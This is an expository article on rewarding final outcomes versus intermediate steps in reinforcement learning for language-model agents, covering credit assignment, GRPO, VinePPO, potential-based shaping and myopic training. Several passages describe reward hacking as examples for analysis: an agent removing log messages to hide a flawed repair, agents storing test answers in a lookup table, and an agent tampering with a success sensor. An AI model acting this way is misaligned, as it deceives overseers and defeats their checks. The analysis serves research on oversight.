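# Rewarding Intermediate Steps or Final Outcomes: Ease of Credit Assignment and Fidelity to the Overseer's Goal

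## Background: rewarding outcomes, rewarding steps, and how far ahead the learner looks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. The overseer is whoever or whatever supplies the reward, which may be a person, a learned model, a stronger AI model or a short script. When a task takes more than one action, the overseer's two basic options are to reward the final result or to reward the individual steps that lead to it.

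A language-model agent might have thirty turns to repair a faulty program. On each turn it reads files, runs a command or edits the code, and then sees the result. Under one scheme, a script runs the program's tests after the last turn and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. Under the other, an experienced programmer reads and scores each turn as it happens. The script's reward doesn't depend on how the agent found the bug, but it comes only once, at the end, and doesn't show which turns mattered. The programmer's scores give the agent feedback on every turn, but they depend on what the programmer believes about debugging.

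### The terms

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives a formal model that fits this case closely. At turn $t$, the agent has a history consisting of the task, its earlier actions and the observations that followed them. It picks an action, the environment returns a new observation, and after at most $T$ turns a verifier scores the whole run.

The agent is the program that makes the choices. The state $s_t$ is the situation at turn $t$. For a language-model agent, this is mostly the history so far, though the agent can't see some of the environment, such as files it hasn't opened. An action $a_t$ is the agent's complete response on that turn. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. The reward $r_t$ is the number the overseer assigns to turn $t$. If the test script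 is the only overseer, $r_1$ to $r_{29}$ are all zero.

Agents ordinarily learn to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards from the present turn to the end of the run:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At turn 1, a reward of 1 due at turn 30 is worth about 0.75 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, but only about 0.05 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference between reward and return with a drone that serves network users while its battery runs low. Staying above the crowd earns the most reward now, but leaving to recharge can bring the higher return because a dead battery ends the mission.

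Two further quantities say how good a situation or an action is. The value function is the return to expect from a state onward if the agent keeps to its policy, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. Fix the first action as well and the result is the action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

With the test script as overseer and no discounting, the value of a state is the probability that the tests will eventually pass. Suppose the agent's current policy would succeed 40 per cent of the time from the state at turn 12, and opening one particular file would raise this to 70 per cent. Opening the file then has an advantage of 0.3.

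If the agent knew these advantages, it would know which actions to repeat, but it has to estimate them from runs that each end in a single number. This is the credit-assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work and defines it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience. The survey gives a toy example in which the first move alone decides whether the agent reaches its goal. The final reward in a successful run doesn't distinguish that move from the later ones, which had no effect on the outcome.

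Real runs are much longer than the toy example. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). If such a run fails and training spreads the penalty evenly over it, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

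A reviewer who scores each turn removes much of this difficulty. A finer measure of the result also helps, though less. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two rewards for software agents, one given only when the full test suite passes and one proportional to the share of tests passed. The all-or-nothing reward was too sparse to guide learning, while the proportional one let the agent learn from partial improvements. An overseer can therefore make learning easier, up to a point, without deciding how the agent should do the job.

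### When the reward arrives, and how much of the future counts

Arguments about outcomes and steps often run two decisions together. One is when the reward arrives, after each step or once at the end. The other is the optimisation horizon, meaning how many steps of future reward count when training judges an action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the two apart. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the value of whatever follows:

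$$r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Myopic optimisation drops the second term and maximises $r(s_t, a_t)$ alone, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero. Neither formula determines who supplies the rewards or how often, so the two decisions combine in four ways.

| | Training counts all later rewards | Training counts only the current turn's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **One reward, after turn 30** | From turn 1 on, the agent learns whatever makes the tests more likely to pass. | Only turn 30 earns anything, so the agent learns nothing from turns 1 to 29. |
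| **A reward after every turn** | The agent maximises the sum of the reviewer's scores, and may accept a low score now for higher ones later. | The agent maximises each score by itself, so any incentive to plan ahead has to come from the reviewer. |

The top-right cell is close to useless, but it shows that the table depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to, so thirty turns count as thirty steps. One could instead treat the whole run as a single action. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and synthesise information, describes outcome-level reward this way and objects that it ignores the structure of the task. With only one step, there is no later reward to leave out, so the two cells of the top row become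 the same.

The bottom row matters more here because "rewarding steps" can mean either of its cells. Suppose that at turn 10 the agent can either patch the symptom or write a test that reproduces the bug. The reviewer gives the patch 0.8, then gives the next turn 0.2 because the patch gets in the way. The test looks slow and earns 0.5, but the clean repair it makes possible on the next turn earns 0.9. Training on the sum of the scores favors the test, 1.4 to 1.0, while training each action only on its own score favors the patch, 0.8 to 0.5.

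The example so far favors summing the scores. But suppose that at turn 10, instead of writing the reproducing test, the agent removes the log messages that would have exposed a flaw in its repair. The reviewer finds this a bit odd and gives it 0.5, then gives 0.9 to the repair, whose flaw it can no longer see. The scores are the same as before, so a learner that sums them prefers this course too. Looking ahead lets the agent discover both good preparation and preparation that spoils the reviewer's later judgments.

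Reward hacking usually means earning high reward through behaviour the designer doesn't want, whether in one step or through several steps that work together. Watching every step may not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if ordinary reinforcement learning still propagates step rewards through the run, those rewards push the agent towards a process that both looks good and scores well at the end, which leaves room for strategies whose faults the overseer can't detect.

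An agent that maximises each score on its own has no incentive to prepare such a trick, but it also has no incentive to write the reproducing test. The reviewer can restore the incentive to write the test by considering which later steps it will make possible and giving it 0.9 immediately. This foresight comes from the reviewer, so it is only as good as the reviewer's understanding of the problem.

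In practice, systems can fall between the table's categories. The survey of deep-research agents reports that developers usually combine the two kinds of reward, giving step rewards at the end of each round and a further reward for the final result. The learner's horizon can also be of intermediate length. A discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, whereas Farquhar and colleagues describe a variant in which rewards count only for a set number of steps.

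Judgments of the process don't have to be made step by step either. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a model grade how a software agent worked (where it looked, what it edited, how it checked the result), but the model gives only one score, after the run ends. That score can distinguish between two failed runs if one came closer to the fault. For credit assignment, though, it is still a single number for the whole run and doesn't identify which steps earned it.

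### The overseer's goal and the overseer's plan

The overseer in the opening case, a reviewer, has the goal of getting a program that works. The reviewer also has a plan for getting there, which is to read the error log first, suspect the parser, and leave the database code until the end. From here on, fidelity means how closely the behaviour that a reward favours matches the overseer's goal. A reward can match the plan perfectly and still have low fidelity if the plan is bad.

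In chess, for example, capturing pieces is a sensible part of most plans for winning, but a program rewarded for each capture may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. Rewarding only wins avoids this, but the program then gets no feedback until the game ends.

Even a careful overseer's step scores are influenced by the overseer's own plan for the task. To judge whether opening a file at turn 4 was a good move, the overseer has to imagine the remaining twenty-six turns, and the natural way to do that is to imagine doing the work oneself. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between asking whether an action would help if the overseer took over and asking whether it would help if the agent carried on. An overseer who asks the first question will give a low score to an action that only makes sense as part of a method they would never use, however well the method works. The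 second question is more permissive, but it still relies on the overseer seeing why the action is useful.

Their best-known illustration comes from Go. In 2016, top players thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol was a blunder, but after the game they saw that it was brilliant. If a panel of grandmasters had scored each move before the game was over, and training had looked no further than those scores, it would have discouraged the move. The panel would have shared the program's goal of winning but had a worse plan for achieving it.

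Go is a favorable case for outcome rewards, however, because its rules define winning exactly. In software, the overseer wants a program that works, and passing the tests is only a measurement of that. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how tests can pass a wrong repair or fail a correct one. Wrong repairs can pass because the tests cover too little, or because the agent looked for a way around the task, for instance by fetching the official fix from the internet. As a precaution, the reward's designers kept a test script only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the repaired one, but that check can't show how the script will treat a third version written by an agent.

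The size of the problem seems to depend on the task. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents one set of tests to work against and holds back another. It measures reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates, which grew as tasks became more complex. Some agents built features that worked individually but failed when combined. Others stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table instead of writing the real program.

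Human judges see things that tests miss, though they are noisy. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. They sent back many that had passed the benchmark's tests, because the changes didn't work, broke other code, or were poorly written. As a check, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 per cent of them. The maintainers were judging finished changes, and turn 4 of an unfinished repair would probably be even harder to judge.

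A reviewer's scores can thus raise fidelity as well as lower it. A reviewer might give a low score to an agent that hard-codes test answers, which enforces the goal where the script fails to, or to one that takes an unfamiliar but sound approach, which enforces the plan. Automated step rewards have the same mixture. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards a software agent for progress on milestones, a form of reward shaping (extra reward along the way to guide learning). Its milestones include passing more tests, which is close to the goal, and looking at the relevant files, which is part of a plan. This mixture also occurs in process reward models, which are trained to score each step in place of a person.

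Step rewards make credit assignment easier, but the question is when they reduce fidelity to the overseer's goal, and by how much. Outcome rewards are flawed too, and a reviewer's mistaken belief need not do lasting damage. Whether the belief ends up affecting the agent's behaviour depends on the form in which the reviewer expresses it and on how many later rewards training counts.

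## How an agent learns from the final outcome alone

An agent can learn which steps to take from a single score at the end of each run, as long as training compares enough runs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they did better than expected and less likely if they did worse.

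### One update, worked through

Suppose a small language model has to say what fraction of the squares on a chessboard hold white pieces at the start of a game. The answer is 16/64, or 1/4 in lowest terms. One update goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers, here eight, by sampling from its current policy.
2. A script gives 1 to each answer that ends in 1/4 and 0 to the rest. Say two are right.
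3. Training subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation, $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean}) / \text{std}$.
4. Every token in answer $i$ receives the same number $\hat{A}_i$. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive number and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

With two right answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives the general rule. If a share $q$ of the group is correct, right answers get $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and wrong ones get $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Right answers count for more when they are rarer, so a single one among eight would get +2.65. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing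 from the question.

GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference model. Implementations differ in how they average over tokens. The original version averages within each answer first, so each token in a wrong 2,000-token answer gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a 500-token one. *OR Else* (2026) mentions a known bias in GRPO that can favour longer answers. Most software libraries now average over all the group's tokens together, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026).

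Either way, every step in an answer gets credit of the same sign. Suppose one of the six failures correctly counts 16 pieces and 64 squares, then writes that 16/64 equals 1/3. The correct counting and the error both get −0.58. Suppose also that one of the two successes counts correctly but reaches 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64. That invalid cancellation gets +1.73. Wrong answers with mostly correct steps do occur in practice. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) examined 50 model-written solutions to grade-school problems, and 16 per cent scored at least 0.8 for the correctness of their steps but still ended in a wrong answer.

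The method works because it averages over many answers. Suppose half of all answers contain a useful step, and 40 per cent of those succeed, against 10 per cent of the others. The overall success rate is 25 per cent, as in the example. An answer with the useful step still fails more often than not, so training usually lowers the step's probability. But each success pushes the probability up with a weight of 1.73, while each failure pushes it down with a weight of only 0.58. The average push is therefore 0.4 × 1.73 − 0.6 × 0.58, or about +0.35, which equals the step's advantage (0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15) divided by the standard deviation of 0.433.

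So uniform credit can be right on average but wrong in most individual cases, which means the learner needs more samples. The credit that the useful step receives varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the standard error falls to the size of the effect only after about eleven answers containing the step. For a step that raises the chance of success only from 25 to 27 per cent, this takes nearly 500 such answers.

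### Why longer runs are noisier

Longer runs tend to contain more steps with small effects. According to Zhang, a model writes about 500 tokens of reasoning for a grade-school problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, averages about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition. Agents take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and their runs routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

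An update sums one term for each action in the run, each multiplied by the same final score. Chance variation in any action can change that score, which adds noise to the terms for all the others. Zhang estimates that the update's variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, and that the signal-to-noise ratio for a single action is about 100 times lower at 100 turns than at one.

That estimate comes from a scaling argument rather than a measurement, and judging by length alone probably overstates the problem. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *VinePPO* that most steps in a model's solutions to competition problems hardly changed its chance of getting the answer right. If only a few decisions matter, credit is easier to assign than the token count suggests. Zhang gives a similar reason why uniform credit works tolerably for a single long answer, but expects uniform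 credit to break down for agents. One symptom is what some researchers call the "echo trap", in which agents trained on one score per run settle into repetitive behaviour.

### Restarting from the middle of an answer

A learner can reduce this noise by estimating the value of each intermediate state and crediting each step with the change in value. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network to estimate these values. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested such a network on mathematics. At each step, they had the model finish the solution 256 times and took the share of correct finishes as the true value. When they gave the network five possible next steps to rank, it picked the best one at about the rate of chance for most of training, which could explain why GRPO does well without such a network.

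Their own method, VinePPO, drops the network and uses the fact that a language model's state is just text. Training feeds a partial answer back to the model, samples $K$ continuations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$, and averages their final rewards:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\tau_k)$$

The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. If 4 of 9 continuations succeed from just before a step and 7 of 9 succeed from just after it, the step gets +0.33, even if the original answer went on to fail. This method would no longer penalize the correct counting in the failed chessboard answer for the slip that followed. The same script scores the continuations, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about how to solve the problem.

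VinePPO requires extra sampling. With the default of nine continuations per state, an answer of ten steps needs about ninety continuations, which training uses only to estimate values. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the methods on grade-school and competition problems, using models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each round of VinePPO took up to five times as long as a round of PPO for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds, and reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the total time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger. It also ended with higher test accuracy than both PPO and GRPO.

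Those savings may not carry over to answers of 23,000 tokens, where each continuation takes a lot of compute. Agents are also harder to restart because, as Zhang points out, a fair restart has to restore the environment's state as well as the text, such as files the agent has since changed. Some researchers would rather fix the value network than sample more. *TPPO* (2026) does this, but still describes assigning credit to intermediate states as a challenge when the only reward comes at the end.

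### How much information the outcomes contain

The difficulty of learning from final outcomes may lie in the algorithms, the data, or both. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied a learner that receives a fixed set of recorded runs, each $H$ steps long. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total for each run. It fits a model $\hat{r}$ of the step rewards by least squares, choosing the candidate whose predicted totals are closest to the recorded ones.

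Their Theorem 1 bounds the error this causes. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total for a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat{r}}(\pi)$ the total that the fitted model predicts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for any policy,

$$|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward models, which must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors. For each state and action, we can divide how often $\pi$ reaches that state and takes that action by how often the policy that produced the data does. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest of these ratios. If $\pi$ reaches a state and takes a particular action there in 10 per cent of runs, but this happens in only 1 per cent of the recorded runs, $C(\pi)$ is at least 10.

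To keep the error below a fixed size, the learner needs a number of runs proportional to $H^3 C(\pi)$. Doubling the length of each run therefore requires eight times as many runs, provided coverage stays the same. Learning from true step rewards depends on coverage in the same way, so seeing only the totals increases the number of runs needed by at most a polynomial factor in $H$.

Shared states keep a model from giving one step too much credit and another too little while still predicting the right total. Suppose two different openings lead to the same position, and the data contain both openings followed by the same ending. The two totals then differ only because of the openings, so a model that credits the wrong opening will predict some totals wrongly.

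For language models, the coverage assumption is the weak point. When a state contains all the text so far, two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states then essentially reduces to coverage of whole runs. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of thirty choices in a run, the ratio of the run's probabilities under the two policies is $2^{30}$, or about a billion.

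The theorem also does not address exploration or computation. It assumes the runs are already recorded, and it gives the number the learner needs but does not guarantee that the best-fitting model can be found in reasonable time. "Step data" here means an accurate breakdown of the final total, not an overseer's beliefs about good method, although the paper proves separately that any policy's advantage function can serve as a step reward.

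Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an algorithm that explores by gathering its own runs. The number of runs it needs is again polynomial in $H$ under a coverage condition, although its central optimisation problem is computationally hard to solve. They also show that the equivalence can fail. In one family of two-step tasks, the reward depends on $d$ features through a non-linear function. A learner that sees each step's reward needs about $d^2$ runs, while one that sees only outcomes needs a number exponential in $d$. Task length can't explain this gap, since there are only two steps. The guarantee for step rewards depends on the simple form of the reward function, which no longer helps when the learner sees only the sum of the rewards.

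Emadi reaches a more pessimistic result about length itself. The model treats a run as a chain of abstract states, in which different wordings of the same mathematical content count as one state. From one step to the next, good and bad positions partly lead to the same places, so the traces of an early mistake fade. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the states are just after a good and a bad version of step $t$, and let $\eta$, a number below 1, be the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. A test that sees only final results then needs at least

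$$n \ge \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

runs to tell the two versions apart with a total error of at most $\alpha$. The requirement grows exponentially with the distance from step $t$ to the end. Turned round, the formula gives a critical horizon of about $\ln(n\Delta^2)/\ln(1/\eta)$ steps, beyond which $n$ results aren't enough. With a million runs and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the horizon is about 110 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9 and 32 if it is 0.7. Doubling the number of runs adds fewer than seven steps to the longer one.

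The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about coverage and about the information the learner uses. Jia and colleagues treat the coverage coefficient as bounded, while Emadi argues that it grows exponentially with length in deep sequential tasks. Emadi's bound applies to a test that uses only successes and failures. Jia and colleagues' regression also uses the recorded states and actions, so it can compare runs that pass through the same state.

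They also measure success differently. Theorem 1 concerns a policy's overall performance, while the critical horizon concerns whether a learner can tell that a particular step was bad. If a step lies beyond the critical horizon for a million runs, doing it well or badly changes the chance of final success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Failing to detect one such bad step therefore has almost no effect on overall performance, but failing to detect hundreds could reduce it substantially.

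The poor value networks in the VinePPO experiments are a doubtful example of fading signals, though Emadi sees them as one. Fading should make early steps the hardest to judge, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the networks' errors grew towards the end of the answer. They suspect that the networks had memorised familiar openings and judged the more varied later steps poorly, which would be a failure of training and not a limit on the information available.

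### What outcome rewards have achieved, and what they miss

The best-known practical example is DeepSeek-R1, whose training Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. On mathematics and coding problems, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*).

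The cleanest evidence comes from R1-Zero, a sister model of R1. It had no preliminary training on worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that its only rewards came from rules that checked the format and either checked the answer or ran the code. The base model scored 15.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, and Nature Asia reports that R1-Zero reached 77.9 per cent. The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent, but its training also included worked examples and, in a later stage, learned models of human preferences.

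It mattered that the base model could already solve some problems. If a model gets a question right once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight answers will contain a correct one, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. Sampling more answers helps with this exploration problem, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more answers per question than PPO does.

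Progress was slower on longer tasks. Nature Asia noted that R1 had not yet improved markedly at software engineering when the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. Researchers have since trained many agents for software work and web browsing, but they have also worked hard to replace uniform credit. Zhang counts 56 credit-assignment methods between January 2024 and July 2026, and 31 of them deal wholly or partly with agents.

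R1-Zero also shows that an outcome reward can leave the model's way of reasoning unconstrained. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and its rewards did nothing to discourage this. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for language consistency, which introduced a preference about how the model should reason.

Wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer is a more serious problem. Some of it disappears with more data. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, which is wrong, so a varied set of fractions will teach the model to avoid the trick. But training will still reinforce a flawed method that gives the right answer on nearly all the training questions, because its advantage is positive under the reward. Better credit assignment makes this problem worse, if anything, because continuations that follow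 the flawed step also succeed, so VinePPO would identify it as a good step and reinforce it sooner.

This doesn't matter if the overseer only needs correct numbers on questions like those in training, but an overseer who wants a proof, or a method that will work on unfamiliar questions, is rewarding the wrong thing. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one advantage of step-level feedback is that it can correct a mistake in the middle of an answer even when the final result is right.

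## When the overseer's mistakes cancel out and when they stay in the agent

If an overseer misjudges a step, scoring that step pushes the agent in the wrong direction. But step rewards can be computed from the overseer's beliefs so that every mistaken belief cancels out of the total reward, however large the mistake.

### Rewarding the change in a rating

The reviewer of the debugging agent scored each turn separately. Suppose the reviewer instead rates how promising the repair looks after every turn, and rewards the agent for the change in that rating. A turn that raises the rating from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.3, and a turn that lowers it back to 0.4 loses 0.3.

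Potential-based shaping adds rewards of this kind to the ordinary ones. The rating is a function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, which researchers call the potential, and the agent's new reward for step $t$ is

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the extra terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

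Every rating between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount, added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so these ratings cancel in a telescoping sum. If the overseer gives every finished run a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains, which the agent can't influence because it depends only on the starting state.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of $\Phi$. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the rewards except rescaling the original reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task.

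The cancellation works from the middle of a run too, and for bad policies as well as good ones. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, notes that under any policy $\pi$ both the value of a state and the value of an action fall by exactly $\Phi(s)$, so the advantage doesn't change at all:

$$\left[Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)\right] - \left[V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s)\right] = A^\pi(s,a)$$

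Shaping therefore matters only because the agent has to estimate its advantages rather than calculate them exactly. Estimating them is easier when a promising early step earns a reward immediately. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that uses $\Phi$ as its initial guess of the action values. The overseer's belief thus acts as a first guess that the agent can change with experience.

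### Bonuses that do not cancel

The standard example of shaping gone wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

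On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the agent gets up to 60 metres closer to the goal in one half of each lap and loses the same distance in the other half. It received a reward for getting closer but no penalty for moving away. A potential based on distance would have added that penalty. A person who praises progress more readily than they criticise backsliding can create the same kind of loop.

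Klassen gives a small version with four positions in a row and the goal to the right of the last. Each move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the overseer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right between the four positions, such a move earns 2 and a move left still earns −1. Stepping back and forth then gains 1 every two moves, so an agent that never stops can collect more than 100. If the overseer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move right still earns 2, but a move left earns −4. Stepping back and forth then loses 2 every two moves, as it did before shaping.

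*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which runs the agent prefers, while a bonus on every step favours longer runs or delayed endings. Suppose a software agent gets 0.3 for opening the file that the overseer thinks is relevant, plus 1 if the tests pass. A method that opens the file and succeeds half the time averages 0.8. A method that never opens it and succeeds 70 per cent of the time averages 0.7, so the agent learns the worse method. Potential-based shaping would add the 0.3 when the agent opens the file and subtract it by the end of the run, so the averages would be 0.5 and 0.7.

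### Keeping the accounts balanced

The overseer's mistakes cancel out only if the agent gives back by the end of the run what it gained from the overseer's ratings along the way. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds however wrong the potential is, but in runs of finite length every terminal state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_{T+1})$ stays in the total, and the agent is rewarded for how good its finished work looks to the overseer. With the final potential at zero, an agent rated 0.9 just before the last step loses 0.9 on that step if the tests fail, and an agent rated 0.2 gains 0.8 if they pass.

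The same paper notes that the potential may change during training, which matters because reviewers change their minds. But this works only if the overseer subtracts, when the agent leaves a state, the same number it added when the agent arrived. If a reviewer rates a state at 0.8 on arrival but lowers the rating to 0.5 before scoring the next turn, the agent keeps the 0.3 difference. Over many runs, this would teach the agent to seek out states that look better at first than they do a moment later.

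In the simplest form of GRPO, a method for training language models, all the answers in a group start from the same state. Without discounting, potential-based shaping therefore changes every answer's total reward by the same $-\Phi(s_1)$. Subtracting the group's mean removes this constant, so the shaping has no effect on the update. The shaping can help only if training credits steps separately.

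Some recent methods for agents derive their training signal from differences in potential between states. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from group statistics at shared "anchor" states and turns the one-step differences into an advantage signal. *TACO* (2026), a method for models that use tools, measures the outcome reward of a probe at two states and rewards the difference. *TACO* treats the 1999 theorem as support for the idea, not as a guarantee for the whole system, because the probe only approximates a state's value and training normalises the scores within groups. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) argues more generally that modern systems normalise rewards, reuse old experience and rely on learned value estimates, and that the theorem's guarantee survives each of these only under certain conditions.

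### A route that the overseer underrates

All of this assumes that training counts every reward to the end of the run. An example shows what changes if it doesn't. An agent at S can reach a goal by a short route through X or a longer one through Y and then Z. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, which is 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The short route is therefore worth 0.9 from S and the long one 0.81.

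The overseer knows the long route well and rates each state on it correctly, giving Y 0.9 and Z 1. But the overseer distrusts X and rates it at 0.7, when its true value is 1. S gets 0.81, which would be right if the long route were the best available.

| Step | Outcome reward | Rating before and after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 0 | 0.81, then 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 = −0.18 |
| X to goal | 1 | 0.7, then 0 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
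| S to Y | 0 | 0.81, then 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 |
| Y to Z | 0 | 0.9, then 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Z to goal | 1 | 1, then 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

A myopic agent at S compares −0.18 with 0 and takes the long route, as the overseer would. An agent that counts two steps compares −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.09 with 0 and takes the short route. This 0.09 is exactly the true difference between the routes. If the overseer had rated X at 0.1, the rewards for the two steps would have been −0.72 and 0.9, and their discounted sum would still have been 0.09.

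The myopic agent chooses Y only if the overseer rates X below Y's 0.9, so some mistakes would not have misled it. A rating of 0.95 for X would also have been wrong, but harmless.

Even an agent that trains on the whole run may take the long route for some time. Suppose it uses Q-learning, which updates its estimate of an action's value from that step's reward and its current estimate of the next state's value. All its estimates start at zero. The first time it tries X, its estimate for that move falls below zero, because it hasn't yet learned that the step after X earns 0.3. Its estimate for the move to Y stays at zero. If the agent then always takes the action with the highest estimate, it never tries X again and never learns about the later reward. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns which policy is best, not how fast the agent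 finds it. A bad potential can slow learning without limit or steer exploration away from useful states. Occasional random moves would solve the problem here, but they help much less when success takes thirty unusual choices in a row.

Now suppose that instead of leading to the goal, X gives the agent access to the sensor that reports success, and from there the agent can trigger a false report of success. The reward is still 1, so every number in the table stays the same. The myopic agent still takes the long route, which is now the right choice. The agent that looks two steps ahead learns to tamper with the sensor.

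A longer horizon replaces the overseer's opinion of X with the reward that follows X. This raises fidelity if the reward is more accurate than the opinion and lowers it if the reward is less accurate, but the numbers don't show which is the case. The overseer in the second version rated X at 0.7, which is far too high for a worthless state. Still, vague distrust of X was enough to steer the agent away, and the overseer didn't have to understand the trick. The myopic training that Farquhar and colleagues propose relies on overseers being right often enough about states like X.

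### How much a longer horizon helps

Between one step and the whole run there are many horizons to choose from. If training counts $k$ steps of shaped reward, the telescoping sum leaves

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k\,\Phi(s_{t+k}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The first $k$ rewards are real, and the overseer's rating of the state reached after $k$ steps replaces all later rewards. The ratings of the states in between cancel out.

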